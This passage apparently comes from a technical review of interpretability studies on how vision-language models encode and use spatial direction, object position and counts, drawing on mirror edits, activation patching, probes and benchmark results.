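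Cui, Yang and colleagues ran this test. In a grid W patches wide, the encoder numbers the columns w = 0, 1, …, W − 1. The mirror edit replaces each number with

w′ = W − 1 − w

and changes no pixel. In one row of a four-column grid, with a red dot in column 0 and a black square in column 2, w′ is 3 − w:

| | Red dot | Background | Black square | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
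| Mirrored number | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Number after a half-grid shift | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The dot's number was two lower than the square's and is now two higher. In a flipped copy of the picture, the dot would be in column 3 and the square in column 1, so the edit gives each patch the number it would have there. If the model now answers "right", changing the position code alone was enough to reverse the answer.

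The edit works differently in each model. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder uses a rotary code, which makes the attention between two patches depend on the difference between their position numbers. Mirroring reverses the sign of every difference but keeps its size. InternVL3 adds a learned vector for each grid position before the first layer, so the edit swaps those vectors. Qwen3-VL uses both kinds of code, and the researchers mirrored both.

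They applied the same edit to the width numbers of the visual tokens in the language model. In separate runs, they reversed the order of the tokens within each row while every token kept its number. They then compared each answer with the one the model gave for the flipped image. The main test was the 383 two-option left–right questions in CV-Bench.

| Result (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3-2B |
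|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as for the flipped image, no edit | 8.6 | 6.3 | 19.8 |
| Same answer as for the flipped image, encoder mirrored | 93.2 | 89.6 | 84.3 |
| Left–right answers changed by the encoder mirror | 95.4 | 93.9 | 88.5 |
| Up–down answers changed by the encoder mirror | 5.1 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Left–right answers changed by the language-model mirror | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The last three rows include only questions that the model answers correctly on both the original and the flipped image. Mirroring the encoder's width code reproduced 84.3–93.2% of the flipped-image answers. Mirroring the language model's width numbers changed at most 2.8% of the answers for any model, option order or image tiling. Reversing the token order had a similarly small effect.

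To test the content of the patches, the researchers also flipped the pixels and then restored the original position numbering, so that only the content and the token order were mirrored. The answer differed from the flipped-image answer on 84.1% of the questions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 91.4% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 76.0% for InternVL3-2B. When patch content and position code conflict, these models' answers mostly match the position code.

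Part of this result follows from the design of vision transformers, as Cui, Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Apart from the position code, the encoder processes a patch in nearly the same way wherever it lies, so renumbering a patch is almost the same as moving it. But the design does not predict which layers matter most. Only four of the 32 layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder attend across the whole image, while the others restrict attention to small windows. Mirroring the code in those four layers changed 95.4% of the answers, as many as mirroring it in all 32. Mirroring it in the 28 windowed layers changed 6.7%, and mirroring it in the last layer alone changed 72.5%. Because the rotary code is applied again in each layer, these results show where the code affects the output, but the direction may first appear in an earlier layer.

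The effect also persisted in four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with extra spatial training, including SpatialLadder, whose gain in accuracy came from its language model.

### What shifts and shuffles change

With only two options, any disturbance that changes the answer produces the one expected for the mirrored image. Cui, Yang and colleagues therefore tried scrambling the columns without mirroring them, which also changed many answers. Shifting the code by half the grid flipped 77.6–84.0% of the left–right answers.

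The half-grid shift is not a neutral control, because it reverses the order of two objects whenever they lie on opposite sides of the middle. In the four-column example, it gives the dot number 2 and the square number 0. But reversed order cannot explain all of the shift's effect, since in InternVL3-2B the shift flipped 96.8% of the answers when it kept the objects in order and only 82.6% when it reversed them.

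Random permutations separate the effect of direction from other disruption more clearly. Those that happened to reverse the two objects flipped answers 18.9–31.0 percentage points more often than those that kept them in order, so direction matters. Those that kept the order still flipped 16.6–43.5% of answers, which must come from some other disruption. The researchers could not tell whether the models compare the two objects' positions or only use which half of the image the first one lies in.

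What'sUp is a stricter test because it offers four options. The mirror changed at least 99% of the left–right answers. Of the changed answers, 72.1% moved to the opposite side in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 90.6% in Qwen3-VL-4B and 94.9% in InternVL3-2B. Most of the rest moved to "on" or "under". When random permutations changed answers in the Qwen models, only 3–39% of those answers moved to the opposite side, usually less than the third expected by chance. A reversal in these models therefore requires an orderly rearrangement of the columns, such as a mirror or a shift. In InternVL3-2B, random permutations also produced reversals, in 40–84% of the changed answers.

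The mirror also has side effects. Accuracy at reading single printed words fell to zero, although about a third of the readings began with the word's letters in reverse order. Counting accuracy in Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell by 18.3 points, but a real flip did not change it. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B answers "left" to 71.0% of the questions even without an edit, and under the mirror some of its answers reverted to "left". Cui, Yang and colleagues therefore base their main conclusion on the other three models.

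The 0.3% for Qwen2.5-VL's language model is weak evidence, because the edit was so small that it could hardly change an answer. The model assigns the width numbers to the slowest-turning part of its rotary code, which turns at most 0.000178 radians per column. In an image 36 tokens wide, mirroring changes no angle by more than 35 × 0.000178 ≈ 0.0062 radians, about a third of a degree. The test was much stronger in InternVL3-2B, where the angles changed by 0.32 radians (18 degrees) on average and the answers stayed the same.

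These tests also left the encoder's code intact, so they can't show what the language model would do without it. When the researchers removed the encoder's width code, left–right accuracy fell to 48.0–50.1%, no better than guessing. On the few dozen questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B still answered correctly both ways, mirroring the language model's order and numbers together flipped about 30% of the answers.

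This situation arises naturally in InternVL3, which can cut an image into tiles and encode each one separately. The position codes inside a tile don't show whether it is the left or the right one. With two side-by-side tiles and no overview image, InternVL3-2B's accuracy was 66.7%, and swapping the tiles lowered it to 63.0%. The language model apparently makes some use of token order when the encoder cannot supply the direction.

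### A weaker source inside the language model

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, a different group (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) examined both sources by patching vectors. Their simplest images show three coloured squares in a row or a column, and the model must name the colour of the square to the left of, say, the green one. They tested five models and give the most detail on Qwen2-VL-7B.

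They first patched only the last token. Suppose the correct answer in one run is red, the colour of the leftmost square, and the correct answer in a second run, with a different image and question, is black, the colour of the rightmost square. Copying the last token's vector from the second run into the first had no effect up to layer 19. In layers 20–22, it changed the answer to blue, the colour of the rightmost square in the *first* image. From layer 23 on, the answer was black. The last token therefore encodes the square's position in the row before it encodes the colour.

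To find out where that position comes from, the researchers trained a linear probe on the squares' visual tokens directly after the connector. The probe distinguished left, middle and right almost perfectly on new images. When applied to the background, it gave whole strips of empty tokens above and below each square the same label as the square.

They then tested whether the model uses these strips. They copied vectors crosswise from a second image in which the outer squares had swapped places, so the left end of the row still received a red square, but its vector came from an image in which the red square was on the right. Only the encoder's information about position changed, while the colours and token order stayed the same. Copying whole strips at any point from the connector's output up to layer 24 switched the answer to the square on the other side. Copying only the squares did not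 reliably switch it, so the background tokens carry part of the information that the model uses. This agrees with the mirror experiment, since the answer followed the encoder's layout even though the language model's token order contradicted it.

Finally, Cui, Prakash and colleagues removed the encoder's layout information by replacing each object with the same object from an image where it appeared alone in the center, and the background with that of an empty image. Guessing would give 33% accuracy.

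| Accuracy (%) before → after removal | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100 → 60 | 100 → 62 | 100 → 43 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100 → 62 | 100 → 51 | 96 → 19 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98 → 57 | 99 → 64 | 99 → 54 |
| Pixtral-12B | 55 → 41 | 55 → 78 | 63 → 42 |

Most models lost a lot of accuracy but usually stayed above chance. In this condition, copying just the squares did switch Qwen2-VL-7B's answer, but only in layers 11–20. The vectors no longer contained the layout, so the language model must have built its own order from the sequence. That order is mostly relative (first, second, third), while the encoder's vectors normally hold both a square's rank and its place in the image.

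Cui, Prakash and colleagues conclude that the encoder is the main source of direction and that the middle layers of the language model are a backup. The size of the drop in accuracy is a rough guide at best, because each replacement vector comes from the middle of an image and so contains a position. This conflicting signal may have lowered accuracy further.

The pattern also has exceptions. In Gemma-3-4B, copying strips from the encoder's output changed the answer when the squares were side by side but not when they were stacked vertically. The researchers interpret this as a lack of ordering information in the vertical case. But their probes could recover vertical position from Gemma's encoder, so the information may be present but unused.

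Pixtral-12B seems to depend on its language model for order in general. Copying strips affected its answers only in layers 8–17, the same layers where its language model built an order after the removal. Its accuracy on these simple images was only 55–63% to begin with, which suggests that the backup is a poor substitute.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, copying the connector's main output had no effect, and the answer switched only when the researchers patched the language model from layer 1 onward. They attribute this to the extra mergers, which feed the first layers. In the colour test by Du and colleagues, only the main entry mattered, so treating Qwen3-VL as a serial pipeline may be safe for colour but not for layout.

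If weak layout signals cause errors, strengthening them should help. Cui, Prakash and colleagues added the probe's directions to every visual token on photographs of everyday scenes. This corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors and 40.2% of Gemma's, compared with 13.1% and 9.6% for random directions. But these figures use the best strength for each question, and choosing it requires knowing the answer. With one fixed strength for all questions, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.9%, but Gemma's rose only from 52.7% to 53.6% because the change also made 18.5% of its correct answers wrong.

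### A token's own address

Results in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) seem to contradict all this. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig trained linear classifiers, one for each layer, to predict the row and column of every visual token in LLaVA-1.5 7B, LLaVA-1.5 13B and InternVL3.5-8B. They used 50,000 images for training and 10,000 others for testing.

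The classifiers could identify a token's position in the early encoder layers but had lost most of that ability by the last layers. At the connector, only the four corners of the image remained clearly identifiable. Accuracy rose again in the language model, peaking at layer 12 in LLaVA 7B, layer 13 in LLaVA 13B and layer 7 in InternVL3.5-8B. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the language model reconstructs positions instead of relying on those from the encoder.

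A language model can do this with simple arithmetic. LLaVA's tokens arrive row by row, 24 to a row. Counting from 0, token 247 is in row 10 and column 7, because 247 = 10 × 24 + 7. The model only needs to know how long a row is, and the researchers suggest that it gets this from the corners, which mark where rows begin and end.

The order of the visual tokens clearly matters when the model has to draw a box around an object. Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled the tokens and measured how often the models' boxes matched the correct ones, averaged over three levels of strictness. They also asked the models to list the objects in the image.

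| Score (%) | LLaVA 7B | LLaVA 13B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, original order | 35.3 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Boxes, all tokens shuffled | 1.9 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Boxes, tokens shuffled within the object | 35.3 | 45.2 | 37.7 |
| Naming objects, original order | 58.1 | 65.3 | 83.3 |
| Naming objects, all tokens shuffled | 62.4 | 67.0 | 81.2 |

Shuffling all the tokens ruined the boxes but hardly affected the names. The researchers argue that a box depends on where the object's tokens lie, not on how they are arranged within the object. When they copied some of an object's tokens into the surrounding area, the predicted box grew to match. This account fits LLaVA well. The researchers describe the effect of shuffling within the object as slight, but it cut InternVL3.5-8B's score almost in half, so the arrangement matters in that model.

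### Why a fading address can coexist with a working layout

InternVL3-2B, whose answers followed the mirrored code, has the same encoder architecture as InternVL3.5-8B, where token addresses had largely faded by the encoder's last layer. Both results can hold because the experiments measure different things. An address is the exact row and column of one token. A layout is the arrangement of objects relative to one another, which can survive when exact addresses do not.

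One reason is that telling left from right takes less precision than finding an exact column. Suppose each token's vector stored its column with an error of up to three columns either way, with all seven values equally likely. A probe for the exact column would be right only one time in seven, but the order of two objects more than six columns apart would always be correct, because the errors would be too small to reverse it. Something similar happens in the vision encoder DINO. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) reports that its position information occupies many dimensions in the early layers and shrinks to about two in the last ones, roughly a pair of coordinates. The three-way probe that Cui, Prakash and colleagues used needs only a coarse position.

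The encoder may not need to keep each object's absolute position to represent a layout. Through attention, the vector for the red dot can come to encode that a black square lies two columns to its right. The vector can then lose the dot's own column number without losing the layout. The mirror edit would still reverse the answer, because it changes the sign of the offset when the encoder uses it. This would also explain why the edit has most of its effect in layers where every patch can draw on the whole image, although no experiment here has tested that explanation directly.

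The scatter-plot probes of Tartaglini and colleagues fit this distinction, because they could locate an object from its patch's place in the sequence even if no vector encoded its own position.

Theodoridis and colleagues point out that the encoder's vectors may also contain the address in a non-linear form, which the language model can make linearly readable. So the peaks at layers 12, 13 and 7 could reflect a position that the language model either worked out from the token order or extracted from the encoder's vectors. Running the address probe on shuffled tokens could distinguish the two by showing whether it recovers a token's original column or its new one.

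The collapse of the boxes after shuffling suggests that position comes from the token order, at least in LLaVA. Qwen2.5-VL-7B behaves differently. Cui, Yang and colleagues asked it to draw boxes around objects described with the words "left" or "right". When they mirrored the encoder's position code, 57.3% of its boxes matched those for the flipped image, compared with 3.8% when they mirrored the language model's position numbers and 3.8% with no edit. Mirroring the language model's numbers is a weak test in this model, but the encoder result is clear. The encoder's position code influences the coordinates Qwen2.5-VL writes as well as its choice between left and right, so the claim that the language model rebuilds position on its own does not extend to every VLM.

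## Why do encoded relations fail to reach the answer?

Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) argue in *Sophon* that open-weight models encode relations such as the direction of a rotation, carry them through the language model and then fail to turn them into the right word. When they showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B 200 pairs of dot patterns and asked which way to turn one pattern to match the other, it answered "counterclockwise" every time. But the same model answers 88.8% of BLINK's spatial questions correctly, and when it gets left and right correct, its answer follows the layout in its vision encoder.

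### Two sets of dots

In photographs, a model can often guess a relation from what the objects are. The Sophon benchmark therefore uses images of dots. Each image shows 30 to 60 blue dots on a grey grid and a red copy of the same pattern that a program has shifted, scaled or rotated. The dots lie on a line, on an x–y grid or on a polar grid, where a radius and an angle give the position.

The questions take four forms. A model has to decide whether the two sets of points are aligned, which way the red points should move to match the blue ones, which of two images shows the better match, or how large the rotation or scaling is. The prompt for a direction question lists the two possible words, for example "left, right". Every form except the numerical one has two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50% on those forms.

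LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Idefics3, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, score 47–52%. Among closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 77.2%, GPT-5.4 scores 81.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 82.6%. Thirty untrained people scored 84–94% on seven of the eight question groups and 71% on the eighth, directions in the polar grid.

The closed models can tell whether two rotated sets are aligned (85–99%), but they name the direction of the rotation correctly only 46–52% of the time, so their good averages don't show that a VLM can name it. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scores 82–92% on left–right and up–down shifts, against 44–53% for the 7B model. The larger model therefore mostly overcomes the failure to name a shift, which is the failure that the researchers examined most closely inside the smaller models. Its average across the test is still only 54.7%, and Gazak and colleagues conclude from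 this that size alone does not close the gap.

### From the encoder to the last token

Gazak and colleagues measured the signal at several points on the way to the answer.

| Measurement | What it covers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes on five vision encoders | All directions together | 83–85 |
| Linear probes on five vision encoders | Shift and scale | 97–100 |
| Linear probes on five vision encoders | Rotation | 57–78 |
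| Linear probes at the answer position of four VLMs | Left or right | 80–86 |
| Logit lens in four VLMs | Right word against its opposite | 48–51 |
| Answers of four VLMs | All questions without numbers | 47–52 |

The encoder probes gave similar results for encoders that learned from captions and for DINOv2, which learned from images alone. The probe at the answer position, the last token of the prompt, reached 80–86% accuracy at each of the five depths sampled. Removing the two answer words from the prompt changed its accuracy by less than three points, so the probe was not relying on those words.

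Probe performance does not rise with depth, which is a little surprising. The last token can only get image information through attention, and in Qwen2.5-VL-7B the question tokens attend most strongly to the visual tokens in layers 13, 14 and 16. One would expect a probe to do worse before those layers than after them.

The language models might also fail because they don't understand the task, so Gazak and colleagues tested them with a list of the points' coordinates in place of the image. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy rose from 47% to 89% on whether two sets on a line were aligned, and from 41% to 85% on the direction of the shift. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy rose from 56% to 95.8% on whether two sets on the x–y grid were aligned after a rotation.

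However, the list makes the task much easier than the image does. The researchers sorted the points by their first coordinate, and a shift along a line doesn't change their order, so subtracting the first number in one list from the first number in the other gives the direction. The control shows that LLaVA-NeXT can interpret the question and compare two numbers, but not that it could compare positions encoded only as patterns in visual tokens. In the scatter-plot study, where some questions needed more than one subtraction, supplying coordinates sometimes lowered accuracy.

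In the logit lens results, how often the right word outranks its opposite is more informative than its rank among all words. It did so 48–51% of the time in every layer of all four models, about what chance would give. When a model answered wrongly, the right word typically ranked second in its vocabulary of 32,000 to 152,000 words, depending on the model, and was always in the top ten. Gazak and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had narrowed the answer down and then picked at random. But the prompt names both words, so a model that follows the instruction and chooses "left" will normally rank "right" second, even if it has used no information from the image.

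### What a readable direction leaves open

Gazak and colleagues call the fault a "readout-routing bottleneck". They argue that the relation reaches the answer position, but not in a form that the last layers convert into a word. For left and right, the evidence supports the claim that the relation reaches the answer position. They did not probe the connector's output, but this claim does not require it, because information that is readable at the last token must have passed through the connector.

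The case for a routing failure at the last step is much weaker for rotation. The encoder probes had already fallen to 57–78%, and the probe at the answer position covered only left and right. The models may lack usable evidence about rotation from the start, or the encoder may hold it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Neither would be a routing failure.

Even for left and right, the probe has an advantage over the model. The question asks which way the red points should move, so if they lie to the right, the correct answer is "left". The probe learns this reversal from its training labels, while the model has to work it out. A model that perceived the offset but half the time gave it as the answer without reversing it would also score 50%. LLaVA-NeXT could make the reversal when given coordinates as text, so it is capable of the step in principle. But when three of the 7B models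 were asked to describe the image before answering, their descriptions mentioned the correct direction in only 57–63% of cases. If the models erred only in choosing the final word, the descriptions should have been more accurate.

The position of the signal relative to the output layer is another possible explanation. Let u be the output layer's weights for "left" minus its weights for "right". Moving the last token's vector a distance s in a direction at an angle θ to u changes the difference between the two scores by

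s ‖u‖ cos θ

In all four models, the probe's learned direction was at 81–88 degrees to u. The cosine is at most 0.16, so a change along the probe's direction barely affects which word the model outputs. This could explain why a probe can easily read a signal that has no effect on the answer.

But the angle was just as wide in models that chose correctly 94–98% of the time after Gazak and colleagues fine-tuned them, so it cannot explain the difference between failure and success. A probe's weights also need not point in the direction in which the vectors differ, because the weights compensate for everything else that varies between images.

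In the study's appendices, the researchers conclude that Qwen2.5-VL-7B "has no perceptual signal", which conflicts with their probes. The model gave the same answer at least 85% of the time on 10 of 11 groups of questions. Sampling its answers according to their probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely word, ended this repetition on nine of them but raised average accuracy by only two points. The probe and sampling results are consistent if the signal exists in the hidden vectors but does not affect the scores of the answer words, since sampling draws only on those scores.

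Fine-tuning raised accuracy while leaving the encoder almost unchanged. This is firmer evidence that the signal can be used, but it does not show how close the original model was to using it. Testing that requires interventions on an unmodified model.

### The route of a correct answer

In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) traced how Qwen3-VL-4B answers questions about what an object is, where it is in the image, and where it is relative to another object. They then repeated the main tests on LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3.5 and larger versions of Qwen3-VL.

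The study used activation patching on pairs of images with the same question but different answers, for example a star to the left of a circle in one image and to its right in the other. Each run patched one group of tokens: the visual tokens, the question tokens or the last token.

For relations, the tokens that determined the answer changed with depth. In the early layers, copying the visual tokens switched the answer. In the middle layers, copying them no longer had any effect, and the question tokens determined the answer instead. Near the end, only the last token mattered. When the model named an object, copying the question tokens changed nothing at any layer. The object's identity passed directly from the visual tokens to the last token.

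Salazar and colleagues replaced the question tokens at every layer and left the visual tokens unchanged to see which source the model follows when the two conflict. In a separate test, they blocked the question tokens from attending to the image. The natural images in the table are mostly photographs.

| Task | Answers that followed the question tokens, drawn shapes / natural images (%) | Change in accuracy without attention from question to image, drawn shapes / natural images (points) |
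|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0 / 3.3 | 0 / −2.7 |
| Place in the image | 0 / 89.9 | 0 / −18.3 |
| Relation between two objects | 98.0 / 91.4 | −10.5 / −34.9 |

How an object's position reaches the last token depends on both the picture and the prompt. With a single shape on a white background, the last token gets the position directly from the image tokens. Photographs contain other objects, and the researchers suggest that the question tokens first have to locate the right one. When the prompt listed the possible answers, even the names of objects passed through the question tokens. Sophon's direction questions always list the options, so they probably depend on this longer route, whatever the picture.

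This study also explains why earlier work on information flow reached opposite conclusions. Several groups blocked attention between two sets of tokens and checked whether accuracy fell. When Salazar and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the image, accuracy changed by −1.5 to +3.6 points on all three tasks, including object naming, where patching had shown that the model normally uses this connection. The model evidently switched to the other route. When they gave it an image of random noise and copied in the question tokens from the run with the real image, it answered 82–100% of the questions correctly, depending on the task. Blocking attention therefore shows what a model can do without a connection, while patching with a matched image shows which connection it normally uses.

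The route through the question tokens is consistent with other findings. Yoshida and colleagues could read an arrow's direction from the question tokens that name its two ends. Cui, Prakash and colleagues instead found that the answer reached the last token from the visual tokens, but their question asked for the colour of a square. Salazar and colleagues therefore class this as a recognition task, even though the model has to use a spatial relation to find the square.

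However, the patching experiments included only pairs in which the model answered both images correctly, so they show the path a relation takes when the model succeeds. The relation passes from the visual tokens to the question, then from the question to the last token, and an error could begin at either step. In Sophon's left–right questions, a probe can read the relation at the last token, which suggests that both steps transfer some information.

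### Pushing an object to another quadrant

If information about an object's position passes through the question, changing it there should change the answer. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) tested this on ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They showed each model photographs and asked which quadrant an object was in, with the options labelled A to D.

At each layer, the researchers took the vectors of the word that names the object and averaged them separately for objects in each quadrant. They called the method direction patching, because it pushes the word's vector from the average of the true quadrant towards that of another:

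h′ = h + α(C_target − C_source)

Here C_source and C_target are the two averages, and α sets the strength of the push. The averages came from images other than the one being tested. Wang and Xu measured how often the answer changed to the target quadrant and subtracted the rate for a random push of the same length.

With α = 5 and a prompt that asked for only the letter, the push had almost no effect in the first layers. It worked best at layers 12–16 in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and at layers 20–32 in the larger ones. At the best layer, it moved 8 to 33% more answers to the target than the random push did. Pushing in a perpendicular direction, or pushing a different word, changed at most about 3% of answers.

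Wang and Xu conclude that the position is encoded well before it affects the answer, but they did not measure how readable the quadrant was at each layer. The object's word contains no image information until attention brings it there, so the averages for the four quadrants cannot reflect the picture at the start. The lack of an early effect may mean that the position has not arrived yet. The layer where the effect begins also varies between datasets. On a second collection of photographs, the push already moved 8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers at layer 4 and 14% at layer 8.

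At α = 1, the shift equals the real average difference between two quadrants, and it changed at most 5% of the answers at the layers tested. The large effects need a shift several times that size. One likely reason is that the visual tokens and the other question tokens still hold the true position. That would fit the results of Salazar and colleagues, who copied all the question tokens together at their natural strength and almost completely switched the answers on photographs.

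In several models, the influence moved from the object's word to the last token in later layers. In InternVL3-8B, pushing the word worked best at layer 12, where it moved 11% of the answers, and pushing the last token worked best at layer 20, where it moved 46%. The copying experiments on Qwen3-VL showed the same order. In DeepSeek's Janus-Pro-7B, however, pushing the last token along the same direction mostly moved answers away from the target.

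The researchers also let the models write out their answers after the push. Accuracy fell by 9 to 21 points in nine of the ten models, and the models chose the target quadrant 5 to 16 points more often than after a random push. In Janus, nothing changed, although the push had changed a third of its answers when judged by next-letter scores alone. A push can therefore strongly affect the scores right after the prompt without affecting the written answer.

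### What "think step by step" changes

Chain-of-thought prompts ask a model to reason in words before it answers. Wang and Xu repeated the push at the object's word with two prompts. The first replaced the request for a letter with "Let's think step by step". The second told the model to look at the image, describe where the object is and then answer with only the letter. The table gives the share of answers moved to the target for five of the ten models, each at the layer where the second prompt had its largest effect.

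| Model (answers moved, %) | Letter only | Think step by step | Describe, then letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.9 | 8.1 | 13.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 15.8 | 0 | 10.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 23.6 | 0 | 16.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 8.1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 6.9 | 0 | 40.3 |

Under the step-by-step prompt, the effect nearly vanished in eight of the ten models, even at their best layers, but it persisted in all ten under the describing prompt. Wang and Xu conclude that abstract reasoning in words blocks the path from the object's word to the answer, whereas attention to the image keeps it open. They describe the jump in Janus as an almost sixfold amplification, but that figure depends on the choice of layer, since at layer 12 the letter-only prompt moved 32.5% of Janus's answers.

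The two prompts differ in their answer format as well as in their attention to the image, and the format may be a simpler explanation for part of the difference in results. The researchers compared the scores of A, B, C and D for the first word after the prompt. A model told to think step by step normally begins with a sentence, so its answer letter would not normally come at that point. The describing prompt ends with an instruction to answer with only the letter, which makes the letter scores more meaningful.

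To check the timing, Wang and Xu measured the push at the step where three models wrote their answer letter after reasoning. The push still raised the target's score in all three. In LLaVA-OneVision, it moved 12.5% of the answers at the letter, at layer 16, compared with almost none at the first word. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it moved 12% at the first word but only 1.1% at the letter. The effect at the first word is therefore a poor guide to which models lose the position while they reason.

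The written answers support a similar conclusion. In three models that still answered reasonably well under the step-by-step prompt, the push lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points, though it had hardly any effect at the first word. Position information at the object's word can evidently influence the answer through the reasoning in between.

Step-by-step prompts also lowered some models' accuracy without any push. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 74.2% to 20.0%, InternVL2.5-8B from 69.2% to 4.2%, and InternVL3-14B from 81.7% to 60.8%, while LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma-3-27B scored 55.8% with either prompt. Random guessing would give 25%, so a score of 4.2% suggests missing answers more than wrong ones. Outputs were limited to 128 tokens, and in a related test with the same limit, more than a third of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's outputs contained no readable answer. The drops therefore don't cleanly measure how much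 reasoning harms spatial judgement.

Wang and Xu also looked for the part of the model that suppresses the position. In InternVL3-8B, switching off one attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) at layer 27 restored part of the effect, raising the share of answers that moved from 9.5% to 15.8%. The 9.5% is puzzling because their main experiment found exactly 0% for the same model, layer and prompt. A similar search in LLaVA-OneVision found no such head. It is too early to treat this head as the cause, even in InternVL3.

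### Answers that stay in the visual tokens

The question tokens can pass on only what attention retrieves from the visual tokens. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu and colleagues asked how often the visual tokens contain the answer when the model gets a question wrong. They worked mainly with LLaVA-OneVision 7B and studied the visual tokens' value vectors, which attention adds to other tokens.

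The researchers first used the values directly, without the language model's answer, to outline objects and to match points between images or video frames. The best set of values did better than the connector's output on all six tasks. For example, the values matched 46.1% of marked points between two images of similar objects, against 36.9% for the connector's output. The language model had therefore refined the visual information it received. The comparison somewhat favors the values, because the researchers chose the best of 112 sets (four in each of 28 layers) by its score on the test itself.

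Researchers tested the tokens and the model on the same questions for three tasks. For example, to pick the image with the most similar art style, they averaged each image's token values and chose the closest match.

| Task (% of questions) | Model right | Tokens right | Only tokens right | Only model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the matching point on a similar object | 36.0 | 41.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
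| Pick the image in the same art style | 53.8 | 81.1 | 33.3 | 6.0 |
| Pick the most similar image | 79.3 | 91.1 | 18.5 | 6.7 |

The tokens held the right answer for 72% of the art-style questions that the model got wrong. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models greatly underuse their visual information.

Chance accounts for some of this. The art-style and similarity questions have two options, so random guessing would be right on about half of the questions the model gets wrong. That would put about 23 points in the "only tokens right" column for art style and about 10 for similarity. The actual figures are about 10 and 8 points higher, respectively.

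Matching points is the most spatial of the three tasks, and its result is the opposite. The model failed on 64% of the questions. The visual tokens were right on only about one in eight of those failures (7.5% of all questions), while guessing among four options would be right on one in four. The tokens usually fail when the model does, which suggests that the necessary detail is missing from their values or that nearest-neighbour matching cannot extract it. The high figure for art style therefore should not be assumed to hold for positions.

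The study also identified visual information that interferes with answers. Attention uses keys to decide which tokens to read. Some keys for visual tokens are nearly the same whatever the image shows, including 14 of the 40 sets of keys in the last ten layers of LLaVA-OneVision. When Liu and colleagues stopped the text tokens from reading the image through these keys, LLaVA-OneVision's score on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, rose from 78.1 to 81.2. Qwen2.5-VL's score rose from 87.9 to 89.2. On a small set of counting questions, LLaVA-OneVision improved from 170 to 175 out of 200. Blocking the same kind of keys in the first eight layers lowered LLaVA-OneVision's POPE score to 65.1, so the model needs them in early layers even though they interfere with answers in the last ones.

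## At what stage does counting fail?

To count the chairs in a photograph, a model has to pick out each chair, add them up and state the total. A wrong answer looks the same whichever step failed, and researchers have sometimes presented a measurement of one step as evidence about another.

### Stones on a Go board

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a very small VLM from scratch, so they knew exactly which numbers it had seen. Its vision encoder and language model have two layers each. The model has to count the black stones on a 19 × 19 Go board. The number of white stones differs from the number of black stones by up to 30, so the total area covered by stones doesn't reveal the answer. Each stone fills one 14 × 14 patch, so each of the 361 tokens covers at most one stone.

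The language model first learned to count up to 99 occurrences of a given character in 361-character strings. Pang and colleagues then trained the whole model on boards with up to 49 black stones while continuing the text exercises. Afterwards, the model could count to 99 in text but had not been trained on images with 50 or more black stones.

The model counted perfectly up to 99 in text and failed from 100 on. On images, it counted perfectly up to 49 stones and was always wrong from 50 on.

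To test whether the encoder was to blame, the researchers trained a linear probe to decide from a single token's vector whether that token shows a black stone. The probe's training boards also had at most 49. Adding up its decisions over the board gives what they call the hidden number:

N_H = f(z₁) + f(z₂) + … + f(z₃₆₁)

Here zᵢ is the vector of token i, and f is 1 for a black stone and 0 otherwise. If N_G is the true number and N_P the model's answer, the vision gap is |N_H − N_G| and the language gap is |N_H − N_P|. For a board with 75 black stones where the probe finds all 75 and the model answers 49, the vision gap is 0 and the language gap is 26.

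The vision gap stayed practically zero up to 120 stones, while the language gap appeared at exactly 50. Pang and colleagues conclude that the encoder captures the stones and that counting fails later, when the language model has to map a quantity to a number word.

They also checked that the model uses the tokens the probe had identified. On boards with up to 49 stones, they hid the tokens of one to five black stones from attention. When they hid up to three stones, the answer dropped by exactly the number of hidden stones almost every time, and when they hid five, it did so in about three quarters of cases.

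### Encoded stones are not yet a total

In this experiment, the probe examines one token at a time, and the researchers' program adds up the 361 yes-or-no decisions. A hidden number of 75 therefore shows that the model encodes 75 stones in 75 places, but not that any vector in the model encodes "seventy-five". A program that adds up the dark patches in the raw image would also get 75.

Probes on the later layers have the same limitation. They scored 100% in every layer of both networks, and Pang and colleagues infer that the exact number is present right before the output layer. But these probes extend the token-by-token method, so the scores probably mean only that each visual token still encodes its own stone.

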